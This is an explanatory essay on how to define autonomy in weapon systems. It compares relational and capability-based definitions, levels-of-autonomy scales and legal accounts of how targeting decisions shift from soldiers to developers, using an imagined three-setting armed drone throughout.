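# Autonomy in weapons as a relation between people, machines and tasks

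## What it means to call a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, in the most common use of the term, is a weapon that finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted at least 30 countries that had such defences or were developing them. States have debated rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They still disagree about what the term covers, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same confusion in US policy.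 The disagreement is partly about drafting and partly about whether "autonomous" describes the weapon or the way people have arranged to use it.

An imagined case makes the difficulty plain. An armed drone carries one missile and has a menu of three settings.

- In setting 1 the operator watches the drone's video, picks a target and approves the strike.
- In setting 2 the drone picks the target and shows it on the operator's screen. It fires after ten seconds unless the operator vetoes the strike.
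- In setting 3 the drone has no radio link. It searches an area that the operator marked on a map before take-off, and it strikes whatever fits its target description, say a tracked vehicle with a hot engine.

The drone has the same airframe, camera, missile and software in every setting. Two engineers could agree on every technical fact about it and still disagree about whether it is an autonomous weapon or a weapon that is autonomous only in some settings.

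### Who does what in an attack

A *weapon system* is a weapon together with the launcher, sensors, software and links it needs for an attack. Scharre and Horowitz point out that these parts may be on separate platforms. The drone's weapon system includes the aircraft, the ground station and, in settings 1 and 2, the radio link. The *operator* is the person who runs the system while it is in use. The engineer who wrote the target description and the commander who ordered the mission are not operators, though both helped decide what the drone will hit.

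*Activation* is the last human act the system needs before it can carry out a given task. For the task of striking a target, activation in setting 1 is the operator's approval, moments before the missile leaves. In setting 2 it comes earlier, when the operator switches that setting on, because the drone can then fire without further human action. In setting 3 it is the launch, perhaps hours before the strike.

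The Harpy, an Israeli weapon in service, closely matches Setting 3. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz estimate from its range and top speed that it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. The person who launches it knows what kind of target it will hit and roughly where, but not which specific target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) makes the same point more generally, explaining that inputs from the surroundings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit.

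Between search and detonation there are many steps, and people and machines can share them out in many ways. The drone's three settings divide the main ones like this:

| Step | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the setting and the area | People | People | People |
| Searching and tracking | Operator, through the drone's camera | Drone | Drone |
| Identifying an object as a possible target | Operator | Drone | Drone |
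| Selecting the object to attack | Operator | Drone, subject to veto | Drone |
| Releasing the missile | Drone, once the operator approves | Drone, after ten seconds without a veto | Drone |
| Homing and detonation | Missile | Missile | Missile |

Most of the argument concerns identifying, selecting and engaging (applying force to) a target, which writers on the subject call the *critical functions*. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) excludes a weapon that merely navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined.

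Selecting is the hardest of these functions to define. A homing missile's seeker picks a ship or a radar out of the background, so some critics say that the missile selects its target. Scharre and Horowitz disagree on practical grounds. The HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless someone fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy also homes on radars, and a weapon of its type does not need a more sophisticated sensor than a homing missile does. But the Harpy can search for much longer and over a much larger area, so the person launching it does not need to have a target in mind.

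Three stock phrases describe the operator's place in a task. A human is *in the loop* if the machine waits for approval before it goes ahead, *on the loop* if the machine goes ahead by itself but the human can stop it, and *out of the loop* if the machine goes ahead and the human cannot intervene. For the task of selecting a target, the drone's operator is in the loop in setting 1, on the loop in setting 2 and out of the loop in setting 3. If the operator faints, the missile fires in setting 2 but not in setting 1, where the drone is still waiting for approval.

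These phrases make sense only when applied to a specific task. Scharre made this point to delegates in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), where he suggested asking, for each task, whether a person does it, the machine does it under supervision, or the machine does it and nobody can intervene. Even in setting 1, the drone's operator is in the loop for choosing the target but out of the loop for the last seconds of the missile's flight if the missile cannot be called back.

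Phrases such as "on the loop" also don't measure how effective the human's supervision is. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* describes being on the loop as supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate. An operator with ten seconds to veto an attack formally has that ability, but whether ten seconds is enough to recognise a school bus depends on the screen, the workload and the operator's training. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people supervising missile defences may be too late to prevent a wrong shot, although they can shut the system down before it fires again.

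### Properties, relations and categories

Mass is a *property* of an object. A two-kilogram brick has the same mass wherever it is, and we can state that mass without mentioning a second object.

Being taller than someone is a *relation*. Nobody can check the claim that Anna is taller without knowing whom she is being compared with. She may be taller than Ben and shorter than Clara. If Ben grows, Anna may stop being taller than him even though she has not changed.

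Treaties on weapons typically begin by defining the weapon. "Landmine" names a *category*, a class of things with a test for membership. A mine meets that test whether it is in a crate or in a field, so a treaty can forbid states to make or store mines as well as to lay them. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), by a former member of the US delegation to the UN talks, explains that autonomous weapons are harder to define because an autonomous weapon is a system with a particular set of capabilities rather than a specific object like a landmine.

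A thing can have a capability without using it. Sugar is soluble even while it is still in the packet. Likewise, the drone parked in its hangar on setting 1 is able to do everything it would do on setting 3.

A relation, by contrast, can change while one of the things it connects stays the same. Suppose that an enemy jams the radio while the drone is in setting 2, and that the software fires whenever ten seconds pass without a veto. The operator has gone from on the loop to out of the loop, but the drone's design and programming haven't changed, just as Anna didn't change when Ben grew. People who think of autonomy as a relation consider such cases typical, while those who think of it as a capability can answer that the drone could strike without the operator all along and the jamming only revealed it.

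A category can rest on a relation, so the two do not always conflict. A person is a tenant only in relation to a landlord and a flat, yet courts deal with tenants every day. Similarly, Scharre and Horowitz insist that autonomy is always autonomy in some task, but they still define autonomous weapon systems as a class: those that, once activated, are intended to select and engage targets where no human has decided on those specific targets.

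### Three answers

On the *relational view*, a complete statement about autonomy must name the person, the machine, the task and the conditions. Scharre and Horowitz, who separate three dimensions of autonomy, call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without specifying the task. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the disarmament group Article 36, likewise examines "human-machine configurations" in which sensors and target profiles carry out a human decision to attack. On this view, the drone is autonomous from its operator in selecting targets under setting 3 but not under setting 1.

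On the *capability view*, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, regardless of how it is used. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this kind of definition the predominant view, and the wording of official texts supports this. The US Defense Department's directive, quoted in Sari (2026), uses the phrase "can select and engage targets". The text that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 uses "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Read literally, such a definition covers the drone in all three settings, and also when it is stored in its crate.

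Other people look for autonomy in the machine's workings. Scharre and Horowitz report that some reserve the word for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways nobody could predict directly from inspecting the code, while a tripwire is merely "automatic" and a more complex rule-following machine is "automated". On this view, the drone is not autonomous even in setting 3 if it recognises vehicles by fixed limits on heat and shape, but it may be autonomous even in setting 1 if it teaches itself what to look for.

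### What a ban or a duty would cover

Suppose that states agree to ban the possession and use of autonomous weapons, and that an army owns a thousand of these drones under standing orders to use only setting 1. If the ban follows the capability view, the army is in breach as soon as the ban takes effect, and must scrap the drones or remove the software that enables the other settings. If the ban follows the relational view, the army is in breach only once somebody launches a drone in a forbidden setting. This lets the army keep a lot of useful equipment, but inspectors can learn little from examining it, because a drone that has only flown in setting 1 looks the same as one that will fly in setting 3 tomorrow.

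A ban based on how the machine works would cover a different set of weapons. The ICRC counts landmines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, because a sensor triggers them after a person has put them in place. A definition that required learning or unpredictable behaviour would exclude mines, as well as a drone that hunted for targets by simple rules for hours with nobody able to stop it.

Small differences in wording can have the same effect. The ICRC's paper of October 2025 defines autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, and it notes that some existing weapons work this way only in certain modes. In March 2026 the ICRC wrote of systems that "can" select and engage. The earlier wording most naturally covers the drone only while it is in setting 2 or 3, whereas the later wording covers it all the time. The ICRC may well have meant the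 same thing by both, but a court interpreting a treaty would have to choose between the two readings.

Duties raise the same problem as bans. In his EJIL: Talk! analysis, legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that "capable" could cover sensors and analytical software that are not weapons, because they may contribute to an attack. States might then have to give them the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari is not sure that the delegates intended this.

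The capability definition does not cover a *decision-support system*, which recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that an earlier draft of the expert group's text would not cover such systems, although some participants in the debate think that they raise similar legal and ethical concerns. If the drone lacked settings 2 and 3 but had software that proposed a new target every twenty seconds for the operator to approve, it would fall outside the definition because it could not strike without approval. This would be so even if the operator had stopped doing anything except pressing the button. Someone who holds the relational view can at least ask which tasks that operator still performs, though the answer may be hard to establish.

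None of this is settled in law. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in particular. The imagined drone hunts vehicles, using a target description file that the operator loads before take-off. With a different file it would hunt people, so anyone drafting such a ban would have to say whether it applied to every drone that could accept such a file or only to those that carried one.

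## Autonomy as three separate dimensions, judged one task at a time

The best-known version of the relational view dates from 2015. It was a reply to engineers' older practice of giving each machine a single number for its "level of autonomy".

### One number for the whole machine

The most famous scale has ten levels. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and Sheridan later reworded it. A chapter by Williams in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume edited by Williams and Scharre for NATO in 2015, reproduces the later wording. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 up it acts without waiting.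 It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Setting 2 of the imagined drone, with its ten-second veto, fits level 6 exactly. Setting 3 is harder to place because two of its tasks are at different levels, and an average would describe neither. The drone is at level 10 for picking the target, since it has no radio to consult or inform anyone. It is at level 1 for choosing the search area, because the operator marked the area on a map.

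Williams adds that the numbers only rank the levels. Level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 7 to 8. The scale also describes different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern who proposes the options, levels 5 and 6 concern who can stop the machine, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person is told afterward.

Other scales measured other things. Williams describes one from the US Navy's research office, one that an engineer named Clough made for drones, and one from an industry group that advises NATO. Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, reproduces another from a Pentagon roadmap of 2011. Anyone who hears that a drone is "at level 4" has to ask whose level 4:

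| Scale | A machine at level 4 |
|---|---|
| Sheridan, 1 to 10 | Suggests one course of action |
| US Navy research office, 1 to 6 | Does a wide range of things under a person's general direction and supervision |
| Clough, 0 to 10 | Adapts to faults and unexpected events |
| NATO industry group, 1 to 4 | Learns, and changes its own rules within fixed outer limits |
| Pentagon roadmap, 1 to 4 | Is "fully autonomous": turns people's goals into tasks and does them without human interaction |

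Engineers tried to repair the scales by giving each machine several numbers. In 2000 Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, split a machine's work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Their argument, as *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) summarises it, was that the right level depends on the function and not on the system as a whole. Three years later a NASA team used eight levels for each of four steps: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. That allows 8⁴ = 4,096 different profiles. (Williams describes the count as the number of ways to choose four cells from the whole grid of 32, which would give 35,960, but some of those choices put one step at two levels and leave another step with none.)

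In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which gives the US defence secretary independent advice, recommended dropping levels of autonomy altogether. Boulanin's SIPRI paper, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), reports that the Board considered defining levels a waste of time and money that tended to feed fears of unlimited autonomy. Williams gives the more technical reason that a system can be at more than one level at once during any stage of a mission. Instead of defining levels, the Board wanted designers to ask which thinking tasks fall to the person and which to the computer at each phase of the mission and each echelon of command, and what they give up with each choice.

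The Board thought the Pentagon was using autonomy too little, according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists. The Board also still described autonomy as a capability. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes a definition of autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. This definition includes the task but doesn't mention the person.

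### Three dimensions

Continuing the Board's argument, Scharre and Horowitz argued that writers could not agree on levels of autonomy because they were using the word "autonomy" for three different things. The first is the *command relationship*, which is whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. The second is *machine sophistication*, the complexity of the machine's processing, which ranges from a tripwire to a system that learns. The third is the *type of task* the machine does. They hold that the three are independent, and defend this mostly with household examples.

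A landmine and a toaster both work by a simple mechanical switch, and once someone has set them, they act without further human approval. They have the same command relationship and the same level of sophistication, so the only difference that matters is the task, which is browning bread for the toaster and killing people for the landmine. Measuring autonomy by complexity or lack of supervision would mean rating the two as equal.

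Different kinds of thermostat do the same task in different ways. An old mechanical thermostat responds directly to the temperature, a programmable one follows rules, and the Nest "learning thermostat" adjusts itself to the household. All three control the heating without waiting for approval while the owner is out. Scharre and Horowitz also use the thermostat to show that leaving a machine unsupervised doesn't give it more to do, since a thermostat in an empty house still only controls the heating.

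The self-driving car is the example that best supports the claim that "autonomous" means nothing until the speaker names the task. The car drives from A to B by itself, but a person chooses B, so "Is the car autonomous?" has no answer until somebody says whether the question is about driving or choosing the destination.

None of these examples changes the command relationship while keeping the task and the machine the same. The American Claymore mine comes close. A soldier can fire it with a hand switch, or rig it to a tripwire and walk away. The charge is the same and both triggers are crude, but the tripwire moves the soldier from in the loop to out of the loop for the task of choosing when to detonate.

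Weapons have long combined different relationships between people and machines. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew were out of the loop for that last stretch, but they had found the ship and decided to sink it before they fired. Scharre and Horowitz argue that greater sophistication need not take any decision away from people. Better target recognition in a missile may simply make it more likely to hit the tank its operator chose.

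### A sentence with four blanks

The claim has a simple logical form, although Scharre and Horowitz do not write it out. In place of "x is autonomous" it puts:

*Machine x is autonomous from person y for task z under conditions c.*

We can write this relation as A(x, y, z, c), where the conditions c include the drone's setting. For the same drone, A(drone, operator, selecting a target, setting 3) is true and A(drone, operator, selecting a target, setting 1) is false.

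The formula helps to explain why people talk past each other when they say only that "the drone is autonomous." The sentence doesn't specify from whom, for which task, or under which conditions. It could mean autonomous from somebody, for some task, under some conditions, or autonomous from everybody, for every task, under all conditions. The first meaning covers nearly every machine, even a toaster. Nothing meets the second, since even a drone needs somebody to fuel it and send it out. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term for much the same reason, which is that no system will be able to perform every possible military task on its own.

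A useful definition has to fix some of the formula's blanks and leave others open. The capability view does this too, by fixing the person as the operator and the tasks as identifying, selecting and engaging. It counts a weapon as autonomous if A holds under at least one set of conditions. Supporters and opponents of this view could therefore agree about every instance of the formula and still disagree about whether an army that never uses setting 3 owns an autonomous weapon.

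Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied software agents (programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf), had arrived at nearly the same formula twenty years earlier. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he wrote that "autonomy is a relational concept". His definition rests on dependence. As *Test Agents* (2018) restates it, an agent that depends on a second agent for the means to do a task is non-autonomous from that second agent with respect to the task. The same paper notes that an agent may manage a task alone at one time and need help later, for instance because it is running low on resources, which corresponds to the formula's place for conditions. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) calls autonomy "relational and situated" and allows an agent to be autonomous from its environment as well as from other agents.

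The agent theorists also noticed that "autonomy" has two meanings, a distinction the military writers mostly pass over. Falcone and Castelfranchi separated them in 1999 in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. In the first sense, an agent is autonomous if it is self-sufficient, meaning that it does not need the other party's resources for the task. In the second, it is autonomous to the extent that the other party has delegated the task to it. This kind of autonomy grows as that party specifies the task less fully, gives up more checks on the result, or hands over more decisions.

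The drone in setting 1 is autonomous in one of the two senses but not the other. Its software can pick a target, so it does not need the operator's skill and is self-sufficient for that task, but the operator has delegated none of the choice. One could count the operator's approval as a resource the drone lacks. The drone would then be autonomous in neither sense, but this stretches "resource" to include permission. Adding "from the operator" to the sentence is therefore not enough to settle the dispute between the relational view and the capability view. The sentence must also specify which relation is meant, and relational writers have chosen different ones.

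*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines an agent as autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. A car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore "delegated", not autonomous, whereas Scharre and Horowitz count the same car as autonomous for driving. Castelfranchi also set a strict standard, but based it on goals. He distinguished achieving a given goal by oneself from having goals of one's own, and according to Omicini's summary, he thought the first was not enough for real autonomy. The drone in setting 3 would not meet this standard, because people gave it its goal.

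The first blank causes trouble as well. Williams points out that defence engineers usually count the crew as part of the "system", so that a Predator drone is an unmanned aircraft within a manned system. If x includes the operator, it makes no sense to ask whether x is autonomous from the operator. He suggests that anyone who uses the phrase "autonomous system" should first say where the system ends. (A weapon system, as defined earlier, includes no people, which avoids the problem.)

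### Whether to keep the phrase "autonomous system"

Some writers who see autonomy as relational would like to drop the phrase "autonomous systems". Kuptel and Williams (2014), in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, a guidance document from a group of mostly NATO countries, advise policy makers not to try to define it, since machines are autonomous only with respect to functions such as navigation or fuel management. They compare the phrase with "radio-enabled platform", which may have been informative when radios were new. In his chapter, Williams proposes "system with autonomous functions" as a replacement. He argues that autonomy, unlike colour, mass or temperature, is "a relational property" that one can define only in a particular context.

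Scharre's chapter in *Autonomous Systems* uses the term less strictly, treating autonomy as a general attribute of a system, like propulsion or communications, which comes in different types for different uses. An aircraft has propulsion whether or not anyone is flying it, so the comparison fits a capability better than a relation. Boulanin credits Scharre with the three-part scheme but considers it imprecise, "if not meaningless", to call autonomy a general attribute of systems, because what matters is which tasks the machine completes autonomously. They thus disagree about what kind of thing autonomy is, though they share the framework and would describe any given weapon in much the same way.

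### Which of two systems is more autonomous?

Put the drone's three settings beside a pressure mine, and assume that the drone recognises vehicles by fixed rules:

| | Drone, setting 1 | Drone, setting 2 | Drone, setting 3 | Pressure mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command relationship for selecting the target | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |
| Machine sophistication | Fixed rules about heat and shape | Fixed rules about heat and shape | Fixed rules about heat and shape | Mechanical switch |
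| Tasks the machine does | Release after approval, homing, detonation | Search, tracking, identifying, selecting, release, homing, detonation | Search, tracking, identifying, selecting, release, homing, detonation | Identifying (by weight), selecting, detonation |

If the dimensions are separate, one system is more autonomous than another only when it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, setting 3 outranks setting 2, which outranks setting 1. Setting 3 also outranks the mine, which has the same command relationship but a simpler mechanism and fewer tasks.

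Neither the mine nor the drone in setting 2 is more autonomous overall. Nobody can call the mine off, so it ranks higher on command relationship, but the drone is more sophisticated and does more. The same lack of an overall ranking applies to the mine and the drone in setting 1. Someone who says the mine is more autonomous than the supervised drone and someone who says the reverse may each be right about the dimension they have in mind.

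The problem grows quickly with the number of tasks. Scharre and Horowitz list ten tasks in an attack: acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing targets (pointing them out to the crew), aiming, selecting, prioritising, timing the shot, homing, and detonating. If the person can be in, on or out of the loop for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements. A ten-level scale would have to put at least 5,905 of them on the same level.

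How many pairs of arrangements can the rule put in order? For a single task there are nine ways to pair the grade of a first arrangement with the grade of a second, and in six of them the first is at least as high as the second. For ten tasks, the first is at least as high throughout in 6¹⁰ of the 9¹⁰ cases, or about 1.7%. Counting both directions, and leaving out comparisons of an arrangement with itself, about 3.5% of pairs have a ranking. In general, with n tasks, 6ⁿ − 3ⁿ pairs can be ranked out of 3ⁿ(3ⁿ − 1)/2:

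| Tasks | Arrangements | Pairs with a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 75% |
| 3 | 27 | 54% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.5% |

Adding up points for each task would give consistent levels, but the total would not show which tasks the machine does without a person. Suppose a task gets no points if a person is in the loop, one if a person is on the loop, and two if a person is out of the loop. The total would run from 0 to 20 and never contradict the rule, though it would need 21 levels, because no shorter scale could register every increase. A homing missile with people out of the loop only for homing and detonating would get 4 points, and so would a machine with people out of the loop only for identifying and selecting its targets. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons is about the second kind of machine.

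These percentages cover all possible arrangements, most of which nobody would build. Real weapons tend to have similar arrangements, so the share of real pairs that can be ranked is probably much higher than 3.5%. The figures also depend on how finely one divides an attack. Williams makes this complaint about the multi-number scales, whose results change with how the engineer describes the functions, and it also applies to the ten tasks here. If they are merged into the three critical functions, only 27 arrangements remain and more than half of the pairs can be ranked.

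Supporters of levels are right about the first row of the table, since "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" form a good scale for a single task. Scharre and Horowitz use this scale themselves when they sort existing weapons into three groups by the person's place in "selecting and engaging specific targets". The argument only rules out assigning a level to the whole machine.

### How independent are the dimensions?

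The household examples show that you cannot infer a machine's place on one dimension from its place on another. Some combinations are still impossible. A pressure switch, for example, cannot track an aircraft. Boulanin allows for this when he writes that some functions may require more self-governance than others. The task sets a minimum for the machine's sophistication, although that minimum can be surprisingly low, as the Harpy's fairly ordinary radar sensor shows.

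Sophistication can also weaken the person's control without changing the command relationship. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish "close" delegation, where the client specifies each action, from "open" delegation, where the client specifies a result and leaves the plan to the agent. Suppose one operator approves a strike on a particular missile launcher, and another approves an order to clear a valley of air defences. Both are in the loop, since the machine waited for their approval. But the second operator has left the choice of targets, their sequence and the timing to the machine. Only a fairly capable machine can carry out such an order, and Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that the more an agent can solve problems for itself, the more likely it is to do something other than what the client expected. A scheme with three command relationships puts both operators in the same category unless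 the analyst breaks the second order down into tasks.

Williams deliberately combines the dimensions in his definition. He describes autonomous functioning as completing a task without human intervention, and contrasts it with automated functioning, which also needs no intervention but follows fixed rules. By this definition, a mine does not function autonomously, even though nobody can stop it. Williams suspects that most defence systems now called autonomous would be better described as automatic. Scharre and Horowitz would classify the same mine as out of the loop and treat its simplicity separately. Their version seems better for questions of control, and Williams himself calls the difference between automatic and autonomous "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much control people should have.

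A deeper difficulty is that the third dimension, the task, has no grades of its own. A machine's command relationship and sophistication can be graded for each task, but selecting a target is not a higher grade of navigating. Boulanin's version fits this better than the original. He presents the same three approaches but puts the functional one first, and he notes that both the command relationship and the machine's sophistication can vary from one function to another. A full description would then list the tasks with two grades for each. With three command relationships and three grades of sophistication, ten tasks allow 9¹⁰ descriptions, or about 3.5 billion.

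Could one rank the tasks by how much is at stake? Scharre and Horowitz observe that decisions differ in complexity and risk, but they offer no ranking. Boulanin sorts the functions of military systems into five areas:

- mobility, such as navigation and take-off
- health management, such as refuelling and finding faults
- interoperability, which is cooperation with people or other machines
- battlefield intelligence, the finding and analysing of useful data
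- use of force

He reports a growing consensus that the last two raise the real concerns. They are a sensible place to look first, but the other categories can raise serious concerns too. Boulanin puts swarming, in which many cheap robots act together, under interoperability, but notes that some experts expect it to change warfare fundamentally. Navigation can also raise concerns, as when a drone strays over a border. The stakes of a task depend partly on where the machine carries it out, which is not one of the three dimensions.

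### Surroundings and time

The drone in setting 3 could search an empty firing range for ten minutes or the edge of a town for five hours, and the two flights would be identical on all three dimensions. One answer is that the surroundings affect how dangerous autonomy is, not how much of it there is, but Scharre and Horowitz can't easily say this because they use time and area to decide whether a weapon selects its own target at all, as they did with the HARM and the Harpy.

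Conditions matter even more in their account of air combat. Some air-to-air missiles have no data about a particular target at launch. They fly to a point in the sky, switch on their seekers and look for anything that meets their parameters. Scharre and Horowitz argue that the pilot still chooses the target, because pilots use tactics and procedures to make sure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker comes on. If a pilot fired the same missile into a crowded sky, the missile might well select the target itself. Scharre and Horowitz therefore advise studying the doctrine for using a weapon as well as its technical specifications.

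So the formula needs its fourth blank, which the three dimensions do not supply. Scharre comes close to adding it in his article when he proposes asking how much autonomy is enough for the job, given the mission, the environment and the communications. He writes that uninhabited undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct supervision in 2015, partly because they meet few obstacles. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy but could not yet find their way through cluttered terrain with the radio cut off.

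An earlier scheme from the US standards institute NIST did include the environment. It scored each part of a mission on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and the machine's interaction with people. It then averaged the scores from smaller tasks into scores for larger ones, which hid the differences between tasks, just as a single number does. A mission with one part scored 9 and another scored 1 has the same average as one with both parts scored 5.

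Conditions can also change in mid-flight, for example if an enemy jams the drone's radio. Boulanin notes that the operator's ability to control or cancel a function may vary during a mission, so even a complete list of tasks and grades describes a weapon accurately only while conditions stay the same.

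## Autonomy as the handing over of decisions from people to machines

In the three-dimensional scheme, the operator's place in a task is only one of the things to record about a weapon. Two other accounts are entirely about the relation between people and machines. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, asks whose decisions a weapon carries out. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, who study technology and society, doubt that either the person or the weapon ever decides alone.

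### Decisions that the law regulates

In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), McFarland argues that a military system raises legal problems when people program it to "make decisions" that the law regulates. He uses "decision" to mean only that the computer starts an action because of its programming and not because the operator has just commanded it, however intelligent or human-like the machine seems. International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, has detailed rules on choosing what to attack but hardly any on choosing a route. A drone that plans a complex route but leaves the choice of target to its operator therefore raises fewer legal problems than a simpler one that selects which vehicle to hit.

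McFarland thinks it a remote possibility that machines will ever have duties under this law. The duties stay with people. His central claim is that when a system makes a regulated decision, control of that decision and responsibility for it pass from the soldier or commander who would traditionally have made it to those who develop the system and those who deploy it.

He identifies five factors that will shape the legal consequences. In discussing them, he covers control engineering, the sharing of work between people and machines, software that learns, autonomy outside weapons, and machines that work together.

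Control engineers separate a controller from the thing it controls, which they call the plant. In one of McFarland's examples, a gun turret's software signals an electric motor, which turns the turret. With a hand-cranked turret, the gunner is the controller. Software that takes over the gunner's job changes the controller but leaves the gun as it was.

People and software can share that job in many ways, and McFarland draws here on the engineers' scales and on the Defense Science Board's objections to them. Lawyers distinguish a means of warfare, such as a rifle, from a method, such as an ambush. McFarland suggests that a system with more than one mode may raise questions about method as well as means. If so, an army's lawyers would have to examine setting 3 of the imagined drone partly as a way of fighting, even if they had already approved the drone.

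Software that learns makes it harder to say what the developer has decided. Developers train such a system on examples paired with the correct responses, and McFarland points out that real situations always differ somewhat from the examples, so the method is prone to error. A programmer who writes fixed limits on heat and shape knows exactly which rule the drone will apply, but one who trains it on ten thousand pictures of tanks may be unable to say what rule it follows, despite having also settled how it will behave. Control has moved to the developer in both cases, but the second developer has less of it.

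McFarland also considers systems other than weapons, including unmanned cargo helicopters and long-range surveillance. If surveillance software labels a building as a barracks, it may determine the target before any weapon is launched. When machines work in groups, their operators may not know which machine made which decision. Suppose an operator sends out ten drones, which divide a valley among themselves. If one of them strikes a vehicle, no person assigned that drone to that vehicle.

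### Who decides what in the drone's attack

The earlier table of the drone's settings showed who or what performs each step. McFarland's question is whose choices settle the outcome. Assume that the commander picks the setting:

| Decision | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fly, and in which setting | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| What kind of thing to attack | Operator, under orders | Programmer who wrote the description, operator who loaded it | Programmer who wrote the description, operator who loaded it |
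| Whether this object is of that kind | Operator | Programmer, through the limits on heat and shape, unless the operator vetoes | Programmer, through the limits on heat and shape |
| Whether people nearby make the strike unlawful | Operator | Operator, if ten seconds are enough | Commander and operator, before launch and for the whole area |
| Whether to call the strike off | Operator, until release | Operator, for ten seconds | Nobody after launch |

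In setting 1 the programmer decides nothing about targets, but in setting 3 a line of code that may be years old determines whether the drone attacks a farmer's tracked tractor. The operator still matters, because they load the file and draw the boundary on the map, but these are more general decisions than choosing to attack a particular vehicle at a particular moment.

The cyber weapon Stuxnet is an extreme case of the same shift. Somebody had to help this computer worm get inside an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) recount in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that, once inside, it manipulated data without real-time instructions from its creators. Its creators had to decide in advance what they wanted it to do there.

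Armed drones have also come close to setting 3. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) describes Libyan forces sending out the Kargu-2, a small Turkish helicopter packed with explosives, near Tripoli in March 2020. It quotes a UN report that the weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator. This describes how people had set the weapons up, but does not establish that the link was down, or that the software chose the victim, in any particular strike. The set-up matters for McFarland's purposes even so, because somebody decided before take-off that an attack could go ahead without the operator.

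But the person who controls a decision is not automatically responsible for it. Peretko (2015), in *The Act of Killing*, reports an argument by McFarland and Tim McCormack that war crimes law covers conduct that coincides with an armed conflict, while developers often finish their work in peacetime. The law may therefore not cover the programmer who decided whether the weapon would attack the tractor. Peretko adds that it may not cover the people who bought the weapon either, and that a commander may not know enough about what the weapon will do to be liable for it. McFarland later examined ways to hold developers liable, such as for aiding and abetting a crime or committing it through another person. The developer's state of mind is an obstacle, since someone who wrote a careless rule about hot engines did not necessarily intend or foresee an attack on a farmer.

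The claim that control and responsibility both move to developers and deployers is better supported for control than for responsibility. It is easy to show that the programmer's choices determined the strike, but showing that a court could punish the programmer takes a further legal argument, which may fail.

### McFarland's later book

McFarland kept the relational idea in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He writes that the legal task is to understand "a new relationship between soldiers and weapons", not simply to study a new type of weapon.

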